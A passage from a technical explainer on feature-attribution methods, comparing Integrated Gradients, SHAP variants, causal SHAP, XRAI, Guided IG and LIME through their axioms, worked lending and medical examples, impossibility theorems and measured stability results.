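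The two-symptom model, in which either symptom alone scores 5 and both together score 2, has no gradient until someone defines its score for half a fever. The simplest formula that reproduces all four scores is

$$5 \cdot \text{fever} + 5 \cdot \text{cough} - 8 \cdot \text{fever} \cdot \text{cough}.$$

For the patient with both symptoms, the slope for each symptom is $5 - 8 = -3$, the value LIME approaches with a very narrow kernel. Along the line from a healthy person to the patient, the slope falls evenly from $5$ to $-3$, so it averages $+1$. IG therefore gives each symptom $+1$, as SHAP does when it compares the patient with a healthy person.

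### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which attribution method was right. If a score changes oddly when someone alters an image, the fault may lie in the model, the altered image or the attributions. They instead listed properties that a method ought to have:

- **Sensitivity**: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion property, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that the model's function does not depend on.
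- **Implementation invariance**: two networks that return the same score for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity**: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Completeness**: the same property as SHAP's, with the baseline's score as the reference prediction.
- **Symmetry**: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

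The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat example showed. DeepLIFT, the method behind Deep SHAP, passes that test but fails implementation invariance. Take these two networks:

$$A = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$A$ and $B$ give the same output for every input. Between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(3, 1)$, the quantity inside $A$'s outer ReLU rises from $-1$ to $1$, while the output rises from 0 to 1. The output changes by half as much, so DeepLIFT's basic rule halves the contributions of $3$ and $-1$ to $1.5$ and $-0.5$. In $B$, the inner quantity and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the rule gives $2$ and $-1$. IG gives $1.5$ and $-0.5$ for both, because it uses only the slopes of the overall function.

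The original paper stated completeness for any continuous function that has a gradient almost everywhere, but this condition is too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021) give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. This curve meets the condition and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0. They proved completeness for functions of limited steepness, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. Ordinary networks have limited steepness, but the gradient may not exist along some paths. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where its inputs are equal, and they are equal at every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$.

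### From cost sharing to a disputed uniqueness claim

IG's formula comes from economics. Suppose several towns share a reservoir whose cost depends on how much water each one demands. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, each town pays its demand times the marginal cost of its water, averaged as all the demands rise in proportion from zero to their actual levels. Replacing the cost with the model's score and the demands with feature values gives IG with a baseline of zero.

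Any smooth enough path from baseline to input, not just the straight line, yields attributions that add up correctly, and each path is a different method. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2$, which goes from 0 to 1 between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. When the path is drawn in the unit square, the area below it is the credit for $x_1$ and the area above it is the credit for $x_2$. The diagonal gives each feature $\tfrac12$, while a path that runs along the bottom edge and then up the side gives all the credit to $x_2$. Paths like this, which change one feature at a time, correspond to the joining orders in Shapley's rule, and the Shapley value is the average credit over all of them.

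Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with two claims, neither of which holds as stated. The first, for which they cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, is that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a problem with applying Friedman's theorem to neural networks. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must sometimes be negative, but allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back on themselves. For the product $x_1 x_2$, a path that goes anticlockwise once around the unit square, then along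 the bottom and up the side to $(1, 1)$, gives $-1$ to $x_1$ and $2$ to $x_2$, although raising either feature never lowers the score. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but no average over paths that only move forward could give $x_1$ a negative attribution here.

They repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths that never double back. The Shapley value is also one of these averages, so the repaired theorem rules out some methods but does not single out IG.

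The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a method that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) fixed the claim by also requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape whatever its end points. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, only IG satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

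Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's sets of axioms includes proportionality, which requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature gets credit in proportion to its size. Suppose a model scores applicants by the cube of their total debt, and an applicant has debts of 1 and 3, for a score of 64. IG divides the score into 16 and 48, in the ratio of the debts, while Shapley values give 19 and 45. Proportionality makes good sense for two debts in the same currency but much less sense for features of different kinds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method.

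### Where IG and Shapley values part

Sundararajan and colleagues use $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, to show how sharply IG and the Shapley value can disagree. The score can be thought of as the number of cakes a kitchen can bake with enough flour for one and enough eggs for three. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, flour is scarcer than eggs at every point after the baseline. Only adding flour increases the number of cakes, so IG gives flour 1 and eggs 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the ingredients can be added. Either ingredient adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each gets $\tfrac12$.

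Both answers add up to 1, and both methods satisfy all the axioms in the list, so neither answer is a mistake. IG measures which ingredient limited production as the supplies grew together. The Shapley value measures what each ingredient adds when the other is either fully present or missing, and both are needed to make any cake. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

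The example also shows a weakness of IG, which is that a small change in the inputs can move all the credit from one to another. With enough flour for 1 cake and eggs for 1.01, flour gets all the credit, but if those amounts are swapped, eggs get it all. The Shapley values stay at $\tfrac12$ each in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG can be this sensitive for networks built from ReLU or maximum functions, and that its sensitivity is bounded when the model's gradient changes smoothly.

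The two methods also evaluate the model on different inputs. With a single baseline, the Shapley value depends only on mixtures in which each feature has either its own value or the baseline's, whereas IG depends on the points along the straight line between the baseline and the input. Suppose the term $-8 \cdot \text{fever} \cdot \text{cough}$ in the two-symptom formula becomes $-8 \cdot \text{fever}^3 \cdot \text{cough}$. The scores for all four combinations of symptoms stay the same, and so do the Shapley values of $+1$ each. IG now gives fever $-1$ and cough $+3$, because it divides the interaction in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this more equitable than an equal split. That is persuasive for a feature that varies continuously, but if patients either have a fever or don't, the result depends on the model's scores for intermediate values that no patient can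 have.

For large networks, the amount of computation may determine the choice of method. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, and following just one joining order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. IG needs a few hundred gradients at most, and the software can compute them in parallel.

### Trees and mixed models

IG suits neural networks because their scores change gradually and backpropagation supplies the slopes. It fails on decision trees, whose scores change only in jumps. Suppose a tree cuts an applicant's predicted risk from 0.6 to 0.2 once income passes 30,000. Every slope sampled on the line from 20,000 to 40,000 is 0, so IG gives income an attribution of 0 even though the prediction changes by $-0.4$. Sampling more points along the line doesn't help.

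Lenders sometimes combine trees and networks in one model. If the final score is a plain weighted sum, linearity lets them explain each part with a method that suits it and add the results. But a lender that wants to approve a fixed share of applicants needs each applicant's rank, so it passes the combined score through a curve that converts it to a percentile. The curve isn't linear, so the lender can no longer just add the separate explanations. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), at the lending-software company ZestFinance, designed *Generalized Integrated Gradients* for this case. It uses measure theory to extend the path integral to jumps as well as slopes, and compares one applicant with another. They claim it is the only correct method for mixed models under their axioms. Their account of ordinary IG relies on the original symmetry argument, in which Lerma and Lucas found a gap two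 years later.

### Noise in images

On photographs, IG often scatters credit over pixels that have nothing to do with the object. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) used simulated two-pixel models to test how reliable IG's credit for single pixels is. Each model's score peaked at 1 when both pixels had a brightness of 127, and dropped sharply if either one changed. Away from that peak, the score rose and fell at random. The two pixels mattered equally at the peak, yet IG sometimes gave one of them no credit, because its path had crossed random rises in the score far from the peak.

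Attribution totals over larger regions proved steadier, so XRAI assigns attribution to regions. It cuts the image into overlapping segments at six scales and computes IG from both a black and a white baseline, because a black baseline alone gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0. It then repeatedly adds the segment with the most attribution per unit of area until it has covered the image. Segments added earlier rank higher.

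*Guided Integrated Gradients*, by Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), changes the path instead. They found that irrelevant pixels can have steep slopes along the straight line, and that these slopes tend to point the same way from one step to the next, so they build up instead of cancelling. At each step, Guided IG moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels whose slopes are closest to zero, which leaves the steep pixels until last. The attributions still add up to the change in the model's output, but the path now depends on the model, so the steps for one image have to run in sequence. Users can keep the path close to the straight line by adding anchors, which are points on the line that the path must pass through.

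The table shows how well several methods' pixel rankings matched regions people had marked. A score of 1 means that every marked pixel outranked every unmarked one, and a random ranking would average 0.5.

| Method | Photographs (Inception network) | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
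| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.630 |

The edge detector ignores the model, yet it scores close to IG on photographs. On Open Images, another photograph collection, it beat IG by 0.606 to 0.557. So this measure reflects how well a method finds objects more than what the network used, which may well include the leaf under a butterfly. A second measure, which does depend on the model, gradually reveals the highest-ranked parts of an image and tracks the network's confidence. The edge detector scored 0.371 on it, IG 0.499 and Guided IG with 20 anchors 0.546, a modest advantage for Guided IG.

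### LIME as an approximation of IG

Summing IG's pixel scores over regions of an image also connects it to LIME, which splits images into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a patch converges to a total found by multiplying each pixel's weight by its difference from the replacement colour and adding up the results across the patch. IG gives the same total if its baseline is the image with every patch replaced. Garreau and Mardaoui reasoned that LIME and IG should still be close for a smooth non-linear model.

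They tested this on 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs, comparing the five patches that each method ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and fell to 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For three large image networks it was between 0.35 and 0.43, or roughly three shared patches out of five. Random choice would give about 0.05. The coefficients often differed considerably even where the rankings agreed.

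IG needed 20 gradients per image in these tests, while LIME needed 1,000 runs of the model. On a smooth network, the two methods partly compute the same thing, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. This overlap disappears for a random forest, where IG gives every patch 0 but LIME can still pick up the jumps in the forest's output.

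## What the mathematics leaves open

Users of SHAP must choose how to fill in absent features, and users of Integrated Gradients must choose a baseline. The theorems about each method take that choice as given, so they can't show which choice is right.

### An input and its exact copy

Suppose a lender's table lists each applicant's income twice, once from a tax return and once from a bank, and the two columns always agree. The model uses only the first column, $x_1$, and not the second, $x_2$. As in the earlier linear example, it lowers the risk score by half a point for every thousand of income, so an applicant who earns 30,000 scores 5 points above the average applicant, who earns 40,000.

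There are two common ways to fill in an absent feature:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the values of the kept features, and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Marginal removal, on the left, draws the absent features' values from background data regardless of the kept values, while conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the kept values.

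Marginal and conditional removal give different scores when only the bank column, which copies the tax column, is known. Marginal removal keeps the bank column at 30,000 and fills the tax column with other people's incomes. The model ignores the bank column, so the score stays at its average. Conditional removal fills the tax column with 30,000 to match the bank column, so the score is 5 points above average.

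| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Score above average, $x_1$ known | $+5$ | $+5$ |
| Score above average, $x_2$ known | $0$ | $+5$ |
| Score above average, both known | $+5$ | $+5$ |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | $+5$ | $+2.5$ |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | $0$ | $+2.5$ |

Under conditional removal, whichever column joins first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so they share the credit equally.

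Weaker correlations have the same effect, but smaller. If two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and the applicant is equally far from average on both, the feature a linear model doesn't use gets a share $\rho/2$ of the credit, or a quarter when the correlation is 0.5. Sarpong and Commey note that, in general, the two kinds of removal agree only when the features are independent.

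SHAP has used both conditional and marginal removal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but used marginal removal in their experiments because it was easier to compute. The most common implementation also uses marginal removal. The first version of TreeSHAP falls between the two. Its branch weights partly account for correlation, but it gives the copy 0 credit if the tree never splits on it.

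### True to the model or true to the data

*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) objects to the assumption that features are independent and proposes ways to estimate the conditional distributions. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye and colleagues, 2020) argues for conditional removal because marginal removal runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In the lending example, these include an applicant with 55,000 on the tax return and 30,000 at the bank. Training doesn't ensure that the model's output is sensible for such a case.

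A small change to the lender's model makes this problem much worse. The new model has an extra term, worth 10 points for every thousand by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. Because the columns always agree, the term is always zero and every applicant's score stays the same. But marginal removal now attributes $-95$ points to $x_1$ and $+100$ to $x_2$. These numbers correctly reflect the model's weights and add up to 5, but they are a confusing explanation of a score 5 points above average. Conditional removal still attributes 2.5 points to each input.

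Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended marginal removal in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020). They reasoned that feeding a value to a model is an intervention on that input, and that the model's response doesn't depend on how the inputs are correlated in the world. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, this paper and another from 2020 by Merrick and Taly both show that conditional SHAP can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant feature. The 2.5 points it gave the copy are an example.

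Each kind of removal has its own unique Shapley values, so the theorem doesn't determine which to use. Sundararajan and Najmi made this point in the title of their 2020 paper, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues proposed that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model does with its inputs should use marginal removal, while someone using the model to learn about relationships in the data may prefer conditional removal.

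Three models that give every real applicant the same score show what each option can detect:

| The model reads | Marginal ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Conditional ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | $+5,\ 0$ | $+2.5,\ +2.5$ |
| $x_2$ only | $0,\ +5$ | $+2.5,\ +2.5$ |
| the average of the two | $+2.5,\ +2.5$ | $+2.5,\ +2.5$ |

Marginal removal is the better choice for finding out which columns a model reads, because only it can distinguish these models. It distinguishes them only because it tests them on mismatched incomes. Conditional removal depends only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs, where the three models are identical. But it can reveal that scores track a feature the model never reads, such as a protected characteristic that correlates with postcode.

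Correlated features cause a further problem when the lender retrains its model, because the model may rely on $x_1$ one month and $x_2$ the next. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change which feature it puts first, so it cannot stay the same across retrainings. The lender can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. Its four-line core proof assumes only that models relying on different features can perform about equally well.

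### Credit that follows causes

Neither marginal nor conditional removal considers which features cause which. Suppose education raises income, and a model takes both as inputs. When only education is known, marginal removal draws income as if education had no effect on it. When only income is known, conditional removal gives income some of the credit for education's effect on the prediction, because people with high incomes are more likely to be well educated.

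*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, a method for users who can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each feature to whatever it directly affects. In one example, feature $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and feature $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus an independent amount between 0 and 1. The model returns the larger of the two, which is always $X_2$. Its average output is 1, and it returns 2 for the input $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 2$, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between the features.

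Earlier causal versions of SHAP intervene on whole features. Setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the average of $X_2$ to 1.5, so if $X_1$ joins first, it adds 0.5 and $X_2$ adds the remaining 0.5. If $X_2$ joins first, it adds the full point and $X_1$ adds nothing. The symmetric version averages over both orders, while the asymmetric version uses only the order in which the cause comes first.

DAG-SHAP intervenes on arrows instead. It fixes the value that one feature passes along one arrow and leaves the other arrows unchanged. It averages over all orders in which each feature's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

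| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1/12 | 11/12 |
| Symmetric causal SHAP | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Asymmetric causal SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sun and colleagues report 3/2 and 1/2 for DAG-SHAP, and argue that $X_1$ deserves the larger share. But their sums start from 0, although the average output in their set-up is 1. Starting from 1 gives the values in the table, where the two features tie. The tie makes sense because $X_1$ and the independent part of $X_2$ are each half a point above their averages.

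They object to the asymmetric version because a cause always joins before its effects, so it never gets credit for what it adds once those effects are in place. This makes no difference in this model, but it would in one that multiplied the two features. They claim that DAG-SHAP is the only method with all four properties they want, which include completeness and crediting each feature only for influence that originates with it.

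All the causal variants need a causal graph, which few users have. They can also give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. This model's output equals $X_2$ for every possible person, so the half point for $X_1$ describes how $X_2$ came to be so high. This helps explain how someone got their score, but it would mislead an auditor checking which columns the model uses.

### Black pixels and average applicants

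IG has a similar problem with its baseline, because a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of 0 however the model uses it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee discussed this problem for images in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even if they form the object that the network recognised, and a white baseline has the same problem with white pixels.

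The same thing happens with tabular data. Analysts often rescale features to have an average of 0, so a baseline of zeros represents an average applicant. Someone with exactly average income then gets an attribution of 0 for income, even if the model uses only income. Sarpong and Commey list other baselines, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence, but each relies on a judgement about what an uninformative input looks like.

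Erion, Janizek and colleagues developed Expected Gradients to avoid relying on one baseline. It averages IG over baselines drawn from a background distribution $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

To compute Expected Gradients, the software repeatedly picks a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, computes one gradient there, and averages the results. Suppose a model scores a single pixel as $1 - x$, where $x$ is 0 for black and 1 for white, and the pixel is black. IG gives it 0 with a black baseline and $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$ with a white one. If half the baselines are black and half are white, Expected Gradients gives 0.5. This equals the pixel's score of 1 minus the baselines' average score of 0.5, so completeness still holds.

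When Expected Gradients and marginal SHAP use the same background data, they have the same reference prediction, so they divide the same total among the features. They differ only in the paths they take from each background row to the input. A 1972 result by the game theorist Guillermo Owen implies that the two methods give the same answer if the model is a sum of products in which no feature is squared or raised to a higher power. This is why IG and SHAP agreed on the two-symptom formula and diverged once fever was cubed.

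Averaging doesn't remove the blind spot from every model. In a linear model, comparisons with richer and poorer people cancel out, so an applicant with average income still gets 0 for income. Nor does it remove the user's choice, which is now about whom to include in the background data. For the applicant on 30,000, the lender's model gives these attributions:

| Background group | Average income | Attribution of income |
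|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 40,000 | $+5$ |
| approved applicants | 50,000 | $+10$ |
| applicants from a poorer district | 28,000 | $-1$ |

All three are correct, and the last has the opposite sign to the others. The choice matters in practice when a lender has to give reasons for a refusal. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report the reference, the definition of absence and the other choices behind them, and offer a ten-item checklist. This takes little effort and would let a reader see that "income raised the risk by 5" means "compared with the average applicant", though the reader would still have to judge whether that is the right comparison.

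### Predicting what a change would do

Even with a stated reference, an attribution may not answer the user's question. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues found mathematical difficulties with both kinds of removal, and thought that fixing them would require causal reasoning. They also argued that Shapley values don't suit the purposes for which people want explanations, such as finding out what to change. The patient with a fever and a cough scored 2, and each symptom got $+1$. Curing the fever raises the score to 5, although a reader could easily take its $+1$ to mean that the score would fall.

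Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, proved that this kind of failure is unavoidable for a large class of methods and models. A lending example shows the idea. An applicant earns 30,000, the baseline is 40,000, and three models use income as follows:

| Model | Risk at 30,000 | Risk at 31,000 | Risk at 40,000 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
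| B | 50 | 51 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A small rise in income helps the applicant under model A, hurts the applicant under B and has no effect under C. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0 in all three cases, because the risk is the same at the baseline and at the applicant's income. If the models instead gave a risk of 45 at 40,000, all three attributions would be $+5$, but the effect of a small rise would not change. So any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant.

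The theorem generalises this under three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. IG and marginal SHAP both qualify. Conditional SHAP doesn't, because it credits an unused copy, and the researchers left it for future work.
- **Some of the reference data is far enough away.** The user wants to know how the model behaves within some distance of the input, and the baseline or part of the background data must lie outside that range.
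- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in any of the ways the user is trying to distinguish near the input, and that follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

A rule might use the attributions alone to tell apart two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. In the worst case over the models in the class, any such rule, for any two behaviours, has a rate of correct detections no higher than its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than a coin flip.

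A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the score, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, though both inferences are common. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on patients' survival.

A worst-case result leaves open how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for very simple models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in 25% to 50% of these models, provided that over the background data the average of $x$ is 0 and the average of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. For example, if $n = 2$ and the average of $x^2$ is 0.6, the signs differ when $a$ is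 between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image collections, training ten networks on each and taking 20 test examples. They asked whether raising a feature raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the right answers, they ran each network on copies of the example in which only that feature had moved, by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and IG performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. Their version of LIME fitted a line to copies close to the input, without the bins that the LIME package uses by default.

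The results on the first question partly reflect how the researchers read the attributions, which was to take a higher attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for the lender's linear model, where higher income lowers everyone's risk but income gets $+5$ for an applicant on 30,000 and $-5$ for one on 50,000. Dividing each attribution by the applicant's distance from the average gives the correct slope, $-0.5$ per thousand, in both cases. That reading may also explain why IG generally did better with a baseline of minimum values than with a baseline of averages. No feature can be below its minimum, so in a linear model the attribution then has the same sign as the slope. The theorem doesn't depend on how the researchers read the attributions, because it covers every way of reading them.

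One response to the theorem is to restrict the models. If the lender knows that its model is linear, it can recover the slopes exactly from the attributions. Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough, because the theorem still holds. The lender could also force the predicted risk to fall as income rises, but then it would know the direction without any attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. A single extra run with an income of 31,000 distinguishes models A, B and C. They also consider a harder case, with ten pixels that might contain a watermark and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this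 approach works best when the user has a specific question about a few features. For very small changes, the plain gradient already gives the right answer.

### Features that cannot affect the outcome

Another criticism rests on a logical definition of which features matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

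One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and can be read as a lending rule. The lender judges existing customers on their payment record and new customers on their income. It refuses an existing customer with a bad record and a high income. This customer's income is irrelevant, because a bad record guarantees refusal for any existing customer. Yet income's Shapley value is $+1/8$ if all eight combinations of features are equally likely.

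Income gets credit only when it joins before the applicant's status, because it adds nothing once the status is known. A high income raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4 if it joins first, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if it joins after only the bad record. The Shapley weights for these two cases are 1/3 and 1/6, so its total credit is $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac16 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$.

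Conversely, a relevant input can have a Shapley value of 0. Suppose the lender approves an existing customer with a good record and a high income. Status is relevant here because being an existing customer with a good record guarantees approval. But learning the status raises the chance of approval if only the record is known and lowers it by the same amount if only the income is known, and these two effects cancel in the Shapley value.

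Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, found a case in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. The case amounts to an alarm that sounds if exactly one of three sensors fires and the alarm is not in test mode. When no sensor is firing and test mode is off, the alarm is silent. It would also be silent in test mode, so the mode is irrelevant. But when the sensors' states are unknown, having test mode off doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. The mode's Shapley value is $+0.172$, compared with $-0.120$ for each sensor.

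They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at each of the 16 possible inputs. They reported the percentages of functions, and the percentages of inputs are calculated from their counts.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
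| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Marques-Silva and Huang's claim that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Non-zero values for irrelevant features are normal, but the alarm case is rare, and the functions that training produces are not a random sample of all functions. The sign also matters more than they allow. The mode's positive value means that the mode made an alarm more likely, so a careful user wouldn't take it as a reason for the silence. However, irrelevant features sometimes outscore relevant ones of the same sign, and then the sign doesn't show which features are relevant.

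Much of the conflict comes from the choice of reference. If the lender compares the refused applicant only with other existing customers, income gets exactly 0 credit. But to choose that reference, someone must already know that customer status decides whether income counts, which is the kind of thing an explanation is supposed to reveal.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes replacing the average score as the game's payoff with one that depends on whether a set of features is sufficient. For example, the payoff can be 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The refused customer's status and payment record then get 1/2 each and income gets 0. In the alarm case, each sensor gets 1/3 and the mode gets 0. Shapley's axioms still hold, but the attributions no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

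Attributions that are zero for exactly the irrelevant features can also be much harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a class of logical circuits for which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means that no fast method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Computing such an attribution would be at least as hard, because it would show which features are relevant. Single decision trees are an exception, because there are fast ways to find their relevant features.

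The logical definition also depends on which inputs count as possible. Huang and Marques-Silva allow every combination of values, including applicants whose tax return and bank records show different incomes, so the bank column, the unused copy in the lender's table, is irrelevant. If the definition allowed only applicants whose two columns match, the bank column alone would determine the score, and it would become relevant.

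## Speed and repeatability: the measured case against LIME

LIME can give two different answers when a user runs it twice on the same model and input. This is a more practical problem than the disputes over baselines and absent features, which concern what a method ought to compute. Stability, the degree to which repeated runs agree, and speed are both easy to measure because neither measurement requires knowing the right attribution.

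### A hundred runs on one case

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They picked one test case at random and ran LIME on it 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied.

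To measure agreement, they ran LIME 20 times per case and compared every pair of runs. Overlap is again the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the single top feature, the average overlap is the share of pairs that agree. They repeated the test on a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, a total of 600 features.

| Features compared | Tumour forest, one case | Tumour forest, 50 cases | Sepsis network, 50 cases |
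|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| top 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| top 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| top 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| top 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

Two lists of five features that differ in one have an overlap of 0.67, so an average of 0.80 means many pairs of runs gave identical lists and most of the others differed by one feature. An average of 0.34 means two runs typically shared only two or three of the five features. The overlap depended on the model as well as the data. On a support-vector machine trained on the tumour data, LIME always chose the same top feature for the case tested, but the overlap for the top five was 0.18.

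The single case was less stable than most, since its top feature agreed in 61% of pairs, compared with 90% across the 50 cases. The experiments also used 1,000 copies, while the LIME package defaults to 5,000 for tables. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so the default would produce a little less than half as much noise. For the sepsis network, 1,000 copies meant fewer than two per feature.

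### Sampling, selection and the kernel

LIME's explanations vary between runs because each run fits its line to a different random set of copies. Two of LIME's settings can increase this variation.

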